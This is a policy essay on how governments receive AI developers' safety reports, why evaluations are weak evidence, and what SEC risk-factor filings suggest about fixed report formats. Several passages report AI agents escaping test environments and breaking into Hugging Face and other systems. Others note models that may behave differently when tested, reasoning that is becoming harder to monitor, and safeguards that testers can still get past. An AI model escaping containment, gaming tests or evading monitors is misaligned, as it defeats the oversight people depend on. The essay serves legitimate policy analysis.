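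The administration began enforcing the duty in January 2024. Its AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had agreed only on categories of tests and did not yet have to meet a common standard. Kolt and colleagues add that the order did not specify the reports' content or format. The confidential reports therefore had the same defect as California's public ones, and far fewer people could notice a vague answer.

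President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about a year after enforcement began. The public knows little about what the reports contained, how many people read them, or whether anyone acted on them.

### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53 requires developers to send confidential summaries on models in internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers must send a summary of "any assessment" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office in writing.

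The office gets neither the full assessment nor the model, and the clause that creates the reporting duty gives it no right to demand either. Its staff include at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write Carnegie's guide, *Trust but Verify*. Before SB 53 took effect, an expert quoted by CalMatters (2025) thought the law's practical impact would depend heavily on how the responsible agencies enforced it and on their resources.

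The state hasn't published what it has learned from the summaries, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries contained any warning about the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. The summaries are supposed to reveal this sort of danger.

### Federal testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could test models as well as read reports about them. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), explained that developers frequently gave the centre versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across the government could take part, including in classified settings.

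This is better access than the Massachusetts bill would guarantee a private evaluator. But the agreements were voluntary, and CAISI could not order a developer to delay a release.

It also had trouble keeping a director. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the administration had ousted Collin Burns four days after he took over in April, and that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the centre as "tiny", still without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

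The centre's pause in public reporting began in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. In July, the centre and the UK's AI Security Institute still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

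The UK institute also depends on goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A government that relies on voluntary access can lose it when there is a new model to test, which is when access is most valuable.

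### The access scheme of June 2026

President Trump signed the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask for that decision, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. The order forbids using this scheme to create a mandatory licence.

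The classified tests cover only cyberattacks, so the order doesn't fill the gap for biological weapons. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers may learn little about how the government evaluates their models. Developers will have limited ability to challenge a designation, and the order sets no deadline for the government to respond.

Officials completed the detailed rules in August but didn't publish them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the rules leave out open models, which anyone can download, and don't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from various parts of the administration, rather than a single office, review each model. During the review, companies have to limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses the model.

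Companies at the August meeting could read the document but not photograph it. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean", and a month after the meeting the companies still didn't know who would review their models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

### Two bills in Congress

A voluntary scheme learns nothing from a developer that stays out of it, and two House bills would make reporting compulsory.

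Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026. The Commerce Secretary would decide which models it covers. Their developers would have seven days to report, among other things, any capability that could materially help with a serious cyberattack or a weapon of mass destruction, and any near miss in which only luck prevented harm. The Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent. The Secretary could also demand records and fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

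The bill contains a safe harbour like the one Kolt and colleagues proposed. Nobody could obtain the reports under freedom of information laws or use them in court against the developer, although plaintiffs could still sue if they had independent evidence of the same facts. The bill goes further by barring every level of government from using the reports to regulate the developer, though agencies may use them to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. An order to strengthen safeguards could plausibly count as either regulation or a response to a risk, so courts might have to decide which it is.

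The duty also leaves a gap in what the Secretary would learn, because it applies only when a developer knows or reasonably believes that it has found something. A developer would send nothing whether it had a clean result from a strong test, ran a weak test that found nothing, or ran no test.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. It was referred to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Representative Trahan, large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including those they use only internally, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found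 an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. Disobeying an order could carry a penalty of $10 million per violation per day. This is the only American scheme in the table that clearly specifies what happens after an official reads an alarming report.

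Such an order requires a risk that is "present or impending", which is a high standard. A Secretary who thought there was an 11.6% chance that a model had a dangerous capability could hardly make that finding, and the bill makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on such grounds. The bill would also override state rules on the same subjects, including, according to its sponsors, California's SB 53. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

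A 2025 Senate bill would have relied less on reports. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the most powerful developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Office already receives the model reports that the Code of Practice prescribes, and developers must also notify regulators of serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American state laws.

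The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Next Web, in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), reports that the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict its access to the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is far above California's maximum fine of $1 million.

The first big test concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to another Next Web article, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

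Both companies had already disclosed the escapes, so there is no public evidence that an official discovered the problem by reading a model report. There is also little public information about how many people at the AI Office read those reports or what they do with them. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models on the market but weak powers over experimental models, which are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

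### Capture, unread files and uncorrected mistakes

Critics of confidential reporting worry that industry or politicians could capture the agency that receives the reports, so that it no longer serves the public. A small agency that depends on companies for voluntary access has a reason to avoid annoying them. Politicians could also influence the agency through its staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the federal testing centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a request for staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

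A body close to the White House can get a warning to people who can act on it, but those people can also suppress it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* raises the possibility of a federal law that would define CAISI's role and increase its budget. A law would protect CAISI better than an executive order, as the revocation of the 2023 order suggests. Sending copies of reports to several bodies would also help. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive them, and Moran's bill would inform members of both parties in Congress.

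Secret rules also make favouritism easier. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start". Classifying test questions is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the name of the office that reviews such models.

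Another danger is that nobody reads the reports. Kolt and colleagues name the recipient's capacity as one of the main obstacles to their plan, and outsiders have not yet seen any evidence that officials used either California's summaries or the 2023 order's reports. A government could easily answer part of this objection by publishing each year how many reports it received, how many follow-up questions it asked and how many models it tested, none of which would help an attacker.

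Correction by outsiders is harder to replace. The Midas Project noticed OpenAI's missing risk tiers by comparing public documents, and an outside reviewer questioned the small number of experts behind Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1. If those documents had been confidential, only an official could have caught either problem. The independent experts in Kolt and colleagues' plan would restore some of this scrutiny, but someone would have to choose them, and they would have to keep much of what they saw secret. The Forum suggests that details of a vulnerability could circulate more widely after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months, which would let more people check the work later.

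Most supporters of confidential reports want them in addition to public ones. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the Forum's tiers all combine the two, so that outsiders can criticise the published summary while officials see the underlying information. This works only if officials compare the two versions. If the confidential report went unread, a developer could send the government an alarming report, publish a reassuring summary, and face no consequences.

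## The case that evaluation results are too weak to build a reporting duty on

Even officials who read every confidential report carefully would learn only what the tests can show. Some sceptics think this is too little to justify a legal duty to report, whoever writes, checks or receives the report. They argue that even an honest company running the best tests available often can't tell whether its model is dangerous.

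### Tests that every new model passes

A benchmark saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological testing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the publicly described biology benchmarks. By June 2025, they clearly outscored the experts and were approaching perfect scores on most of these benchmarks. The main exception was SecureBio's virology test, though models had also overtaken the experts there, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

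Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous. Suppose that all dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones beat the experts. A regulator who thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous should raise that estimate to only about 21% after learning that it beat the experts.

Tests of other abilities have stopped being informative in the same way. Anthropic gave its models a set of AI research tasks because a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up AI research much. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, exceeded the top human marks on all of them, as the models just before it had. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the set "no longer provides evidence" that a model falls short of the danger threshold. It turned to other evidence, such as trends across many benchmarks and the impressions of its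 own staff, and admitted that those impressions were "inherently subjective". They are also much harder for an auditor to check than a score, which can be recalculated from the logs.

Private tests might fill the gap if readers knew more about them. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, people using only the internet scored 25% at planning to acquire a biological weapon, and Anthropic set one of its thresholds for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg point out that this seems to require a score of 125%, and Anthropic didn't state in its report whether scores could go above 100%. Yet Anthropic had published more than anyone else. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risks at all.

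### From a good score to a weapon

A test can also measure the wrong thing. ProtocolQA, a common biology benchmark, tests whether a model can find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people make, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They think the virology test is much better because it covers practical knowledge that people rarely write down.

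Those most sceptical about AI and biological weapons say that even this misses the main obstacles. Making a virus takes manual skill, which people acquire by practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Written tests measure neither. Ho and Berg suspect that the point about manual skill is somewhat overstated, since virologists don't seem to treat it as a bigger obstacle than the others. They also note a reply to the point about laboratories, which is that quite a lot of people already have access to one. Trials in real laboratories would help to settle the matter, but a trial that supplies the equipment may exaggerate what an amateur could do, and one that ends after a few weeks may understate what a determined group could do.

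Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish only the minimum a model can do, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Testers can look for such behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but this method is becoming less reliable. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

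Researchers don't agree on what should replace the present methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing these risks. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure whether advanced AI is safe.

These weaknesses make evaluation results a poor basis for claiming that a model is safe, but they don't mean a regulator should ignore the results. Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests give no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule the danger out.

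### Incident reports, or no mandate at all

Some sceptics think governments should study what goes wrong after a model is released. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue that many risks depend on how people use a model and may become apparent only during use, which limits what earlier testing can achieve. They propose a system like those that collect reports of harm from medicines and transport. Companies would have to report a short list of severe, narrowly defined events, and could report lesser harms voluntarily. They warn that a broader duty could discourage people from taking part or overwhelm officials with poor data.

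Incident reports record harms and near misses directly, so they need no proxy. They are very good evidence about common harms, such as errors in medical software, but much less useful for rare catastrophes, where the first report could come after many people have died. Near misses help only if someone notices them, and a person who gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen has a strong reason to hide it. A narrow list of reportable incidents can also exclude important events, as California's did with the attack on Hugging Face. Gailmard and colleagues call incident reporting a critical first step, which allows for reports on tests as well.

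Other sceptics think mandates are too burdensome for the safety they provide. The executive order behind the federal access scheme of June 2026 opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Gailmard and colleagues point to the staff and equipment that a government needs for licensing, audits or active monitoring. The federal testing centre had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, when Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion.

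Cost is a stronger objection to frequent retests than to a duty to report results that a company already has. The large developers run these tests anyway, so writing up the results adds little cost. It would be a more serious problem if officials took a clean report as proof of safety and stopped looking for dangers.

### Making developers defend the link

*Declare and Justify* offers a middle position, under which a developer may use test results to argue that its model is safe but must state and defend the assumptions that connect the results to that conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish these assumptions, as far as they safely can, and independent experts to review them. They identify three main assumptions behind a claim about an existing model and think all three are easier to defend when the danger is human misuse than when it is a model acting by itself.

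| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to serious harm | Possible to defend, if they can find every route that attackers could | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous one | Possible, with enough expertise | No clear way to defend it |
| Evaluators have elicited enough of the model's ability | Possible, if they have better access than attackers do | No clear way to defend it |

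A trial from the Mythos Preview system card shows how this would work for a biological claim. Twelve biologists with PhD-level training each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, using a version of the model without safeguards. The markers looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The protocols contained 4.3 of these on average, and the best contained two. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

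Suppose a developer concluded from such a result that its model can't significantly help a science graduate make a known virus. (Anthropic didn't conclude this, writing that it was hard to be confident either way.) The developer would still have to defend all three assumptions, although it counts in its favour that the participants were better trained than the graduate in the claim.

The claim depends on synthetic DNA being the route to harm that matters. An attacker might instead look for an existing sample or choose an agent that is easier to make. The developer would have to explain which routes it considered, who helped to find them and why it set the others aside. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

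**The proxy.** The developer also assumes that someone who can't write a sound protocol in 16 hours can't make the virus. This is the weakest part of the argument. A real attacker could spend months on the work, see a step fail and ask the model what went wrong, so a protocol with two fatal errors might work after two corrections. The developer could reply that even a perfect protocol isn't enough, because the laboratory work is difficult for experts too. That is true, but then the claim depends on the difficulty of the laboratory work, and the trial adds little support.

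The developer could defend its elicitation more easily. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself with extra tools, and these averaged 4.0 fatal errors, so a lack of tools probably wasn't hiding much ability. The biologists used an earlier version of the model than the one partners received. Anthropic compared the two versions on automated tests and judged their dangerous abilities similar. A developer that relies on such a judgment should show the comparison.

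The developer could defend the narrower claim that trained biologists using this model did not produce a complete protocol in 16 hours. A regulator would then know that the broader claim about science graduates needs other evidence.

A forecast about the next model needs even more assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart list seven, including that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. The virology trial provides little evidence about this. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 fatal errors on average, while those using the newer Opus 4.6 made 6.6. These figures don't establish a reliable trend, because each group had ten people and the conditions differed slightly.

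Barnett and Thiergart propose a moderate reporting requirement, but they think governments could also require a developer of high-risk systems to stop development if its assumptions don't hold with "very high probability". They also think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, so the rule might stop frontier development altogether. A legislature could require developers to list their assumptions without adopting that penalty. It would then have to guard against boilerplate, because "our experts considered all relevant threats" is as easy to write as "no concern". Review by outside experts is therefore the part of the proposal most worth keeping.

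### What Mythos Preview showed

The sceptics' objections apply mainly to clean results, which a regulator can discount if it knows the test was weak. An alarming result requires fewer assumptions, because a break-in during a test shows that the model can break into that system. The best evidence that alarming results can lead a government to act comes from Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview's scores on older hacking tests were nearly useless. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public benchmark, in all ten attempts, and Anthropic said the benchmark was no longer informative enough. A new test was more informative. Anthropic gave the model crashes found in an older version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into a working attack. Mythos Preview did this reliably, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The test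 left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every success in the 250 trials used the same two bugs, so the trials were much less independent than their number suggests. When Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test, the model still did better than its predecessors.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

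Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes that the programme grew from 20 organisations to 150. Anthropic's own policy on catastrophic risk didn't require any of this. In the model's system card, the company concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low", but under that policy it assessed only biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research. The hacking results were in a separate chapter. Officials who read only the verdicts on the policy's thresholds would have missed the most important finding, so a required format should leave room for dangers that the developer's framework doesn't cover.

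Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on April 7, the date of the system card, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest banks to warn them about the model and others like it. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Ten days later, the White House, which was seeking wider access to the model, met Anthropic's chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

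The legal response was much weaker. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Hassett suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines, but technology companies and other parts of the White House resisted. The administration planned to issue an order on May 21, withdrew it at the last minute, cut the proposed period of government access from 90 days to 30, and kept the scheme voluntary. A week after the president signed the order, Anthropic released two models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards.

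This is good evidence that test results can get officials to act, but weaker evidence for a duty to publish them. Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with officials before it announced the model, so the private warning may have mattered more than the system card. Anthropic also volunteered the information, whereas another company might have found the same abilities and released the model without reporting them.

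Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit known flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they compared them on nearly saturated benchmarks, but newer and harder tests showed the gap.

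Others had relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview. The UK institute at first reported that the model couldn't complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. Epoch AI notes that the version given to partners later completed it in three of ten attempts. A report that names the model but not the version tested can therefore mislead readers.

The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, which is unusually well-checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic's warning was right about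 the model's ability to exploit flaws but may have overstated its ability to find them. The officials who acted in April could not have known this from benchmark scores, because the tests that would have separated the two abilities were saturated or didn't exist.

### When safety depends on the safeguards

Anthropic couldn't confidently say whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, so it applied strong safeguards anyway. The system card says that when safeguards are sufficient, the company may write less about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the question is then "less load-bearing". Anthropic used to base its argument for safety on the model being unable to do much harm, but now bases it on people who want to do harm being unable to get the model's help.

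A report that supports the second argument has to show regulators how long skilled testers took to get past the safeguards and what help they then obtained. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but that testers could still get round every system's safeguards in some way. A developer could describe either generation's safeguards as "robust", so the developer's report should give the time.

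Regulators also need to know which users are exempt from blocking. Anthropic monitored Project Glasswing partners for misuse of the model's hacking skills but didn't block their requests, because defenders needed those skills. Results from tests with blocking switched on would not have applied to the version the partners were using. The report should also cover protection against theft, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards.

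Tests of safeguards have some of the same weaknesses as tests of capabilities. What a government team achieves in several hours is only a rough guide to what a patient criminal group could do in a month. Regulators also still need capability results to judge how strong the safeguards should be and how much damage a failure could cause. If developers report less about dangerous abilities once safeguards are in place, officials will know less about what a model can do if someone gets past them.

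## Does a fixed format produce information or filler? Evidence from company filings

Lawmakers have to decide how much of a report's format to prescribe, whether it covers a model's abilities or its safeguards. One US rule on company filings prescribes little more than a heading. Since December 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has required most listed companies to include a section on risk factors in their annual reports. The section must describe "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky", but companies don't have to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost.

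Mandatory risk disclosures can be hard to take seriously. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) quotes the gunmaker Remington, which warned investors about economic downturns, risks it didn't yet know about, and "weather and other Acts of God", a list almost any company could have printed.

### Why lawyers prefer long lists

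A company that publishes a forecast risks a lawsuit if the forecast turns out wrong. A 1995 law protects companies that accompany their forecasts with "meaningful" warnings, and the risk factor section is now the main place for such warnings. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) describes this protection as a benefit the SEC didn't intend when it wrote the rule requiring that section.

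Congress indicated that boilerplate would not earn the protection. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, examined whether judges and SEC staff penalise it. For the 2018 version of the paper, they read more than 500 judicial opinions. When judges rejected a company's warnings, the most common reason was that it had left out a material risk. A vague warning covers more possible misfortunes than a specific one, so it is safer for the company. Some judges also took length as a sign of substance, and one cited Motorola's more than eight pages of risk factors.

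In 144 lawsuits where the judge ruled on the warnings, longer and less specific risk-factor sections were less likely to fail in court. SEC staff seem to reward a different kind of boilerplate, the standard phrases of a company's industry. Among 33,725 annual filings, those that used such phrases were less likely to draw a critical letter about risk factors. When the staff wrote, they often asked for more specific wording but rarely for less text. In a random sample of 200 letters, they asked a company to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only seven times.

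These findings are correlations, and the lawsuit data cover only companies that were sued. They still offer a plausible reason why companies ignore official advice to be brief and specific. SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives an AI developer's lawyers much the same reason to prefer vague statements, which are hard to prove false.

### Did investors learn anything?

Campbell and colleagues found that the sections had some value on average, although Remington's list suggests that they were worthless. They studied 9,076 company-years from fiscal 2005 to 2008, when the average section had 4,902 words, about a tenth of the annual report. They counted risk-related words, sorted them into categories such as financial, tax and legal risk, and compared the counts with what investors could already measure about each company.

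Companies with more debt, more volatile shares and lower profits wrote more about risk, and the risks they emphasized matched their circumstances. By the study's estimates, a company with debts worth half its assets devoted about seven percentage points more of its risk vocabulary to financial risk than a similar company with no debt. The average share was 13%.

This shows that different facts produced different text, which is the first condition for an informative report. To test whether the text changed readers' views, Campbell and colleagues predicted each section from the company's previous one and its known risks. The prediction accounted for about 80% of the variation, and they treated the rest as news. Companies with more unexpected risk language had lower returns around the filing date and more volatile shares afterwards. Readers could therefore have guessed most of what the sections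 contained, but they seem to have learned something from the rest.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, examined whether specific wording made a difference. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the length of the risk-factor section. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than a sentence that names neither the region nor the supplier. The average section had about five such items per 100 words.

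In 14,865 company-years, more specific sections were associated with larger share price movements, up or down, in the three days around the filing. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity added 0.08 percentage points to an average movement of about 4%. Numbers, especially sums of money and dates, accounted for most of this, while the effect of names was too weak to distinguish from chance. Hope and colleagues also tested whether companies with more specific sections already had more volatile shares. They compared each company's 2006 wording with its share price from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed, and found no relationship.

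Their other test is closer to a regulator's work because it examines how well experts judge risk. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley give each company a central, an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation. If they understand a company's risks, a wider gap between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations should predict a larger error in the central one a year later. Across 627 company-years, this held for the fifth with the most specific risk sections but not for the fifth with the least specific. The sample comes from a single bank, and companies that write specifically may be easier to understand for other reasons. Still, the result is some evidence that specific text helps experts judge risk.

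### Longer reports and weaker signals

In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The amount of boilerplate, which they identified by four-word phrases extremely common across companies, tripled, as did the amount of text that companies repeated from the year before.

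Software sorted the text into 150 topics, and three of them accounted for virtually all the growth. Fair value accounting added about 4,300 words to the median report, internal controls 2,200 and risk factors 2,100. The next topic added fewer than 600. The increases all followed new reporting rules. Companies to which a rule hardly applied often wrote at length anyway, and their text was especially generic. They did this less under the fair value rules, where they seem to have felt freer to write only about what was material. This is a point in favour of leaving developers some discretion.

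Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any one of these findings, because Dyer and colleagues take such a high-level view. They also measured the wording, not its usefulness. Hope and colleagues found that companies added specific details over the years, but more slowly than they added words, so the growth may have diluted the information without removing any.

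Later evidence is more worrying. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, confirmed that share, option and bond markets reacted to unexpected risk disclosures in 2006 to 2008, but found much weaker reactions in 2009 to 2014. The disclosures also became a poorer guide to companies' later risk of bankruptcy, so the reactions probably weakened because the text had become less informative, not just because investors were less nervous after the financial crisis. Campbell and colleagues' favourable result comes entirely from the earlier period, and Hope and colleagues' sample, which ends in 2011, covers parts of both.

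Copying is one likely cause of filler. *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a post by the law firm Allen Matkins, describes a study by four law professors of what 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 from 2020 to 2023. The pandemic was new, so companies had no old text to reuse, and it affected an airline very differently from a software company. Even so, the professors found "follow the leader" behavior, with companies copying the earliest disclosures.

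In 2020 the SEC amended its risk factor rule because the sections were becoming longer and more generic, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (2021). One change requires a company whose section exceeds 15 pages to add a summary of up to two pages, as the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* explains. *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023) reports that large companies' sections grew after the amendment and levelled off only in 2023. The amendment made long sections slightly more work to write but did not remove the legal reasons for writing them.

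### The news is in the changes

When lawyers reuse last year's text, any change to it is a stronger signal, because somebody must have had a reason to make it. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each American company's quarterly and annual reports with its earlier ones. An investor who bought shares in companies whose reports had changed little and bet against those whose reports had changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month after adjustment for risk, or more than 22% a year. Changes in annual reports also predicted lower profits, bad news and bankruptcies.

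Share prices didn't react when the altered reports came out. Cohen and colleagues conclude that investors weren't paying attention, although the old and new versions were both public. This complicates the finding of Beatty and colleagues, since the market can react weakly to informative text if readers miss the information. The bankruptcy result doesn't depend on attention, so it is still evidence that the text was uninformative. If professional investors with money at stake overlook changes in documents, a busy official probably will too, unless the developer has to point them out.

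A compulsory list of changes could also become boilerplate. Some evidence comes from quarterly reports, in which companies must update their risk factors. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies with an update had lower returns around the filing date than companies without one, so the updates contained bad news. But Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, found that investors and analysts reacted too little at first, mainly to updates that were important but vague about how the risk would affect the business. Beatty and colleagues found that the decline in the market's reaction to annual reports came from newly added risks, not repeated ones. A duty to report changes therefore needs to cover their size and what they affect.

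### Tagged figures

The financial statements in the same annual reports follow far stricter rules. Accounting standards define revenue and debt, and in 2009 the SEC began phasing in a requirement for companies to tag each figure in a machine-readable format called XBRL. Software can then collect the same figure from thousands of companies. Blankespoor (2016), cited by Dyer and colleagues, found that companies disclosed more numbers after XBRL arrived, perhaps because readers could now process them more easily. Even so, numbers became scarcer relative to words over the whole period that Dyer and colleagues studied.

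Tagging made some errors easier to find and introduced others. Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010), in *Does It Add Up?*, checked the arithmetic in the first tagged filings of about 400 large companies and found errors in roughly a quarter of them. The companies were new to tagging, so this is weak evidence about the quality of tagging today.

Custom tags are a more lasting problem. A company may invent a tag when no standard one fits its business, but software can't then match the tagged figure with a comparable one in another company's report. *Flex or Break?* (Debreceny et al., 2011) found that about 40% of the custom tags it examined were unnecessary, because a standard tag with the same meaning already existed.

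An AI developer that runs its own variant of a common test, such as a virology test, has in effect created a custom tag, and readers can't compare its score with anyone else's. Sometimes the developer has a good reason, as OpenAI did when it made ProtocolQA harder. A sensible rule would let developers use a variant if they explained why and also reported a score on the standard version, at least until that version became too easy to be useful.

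### A checklist with editors behind it

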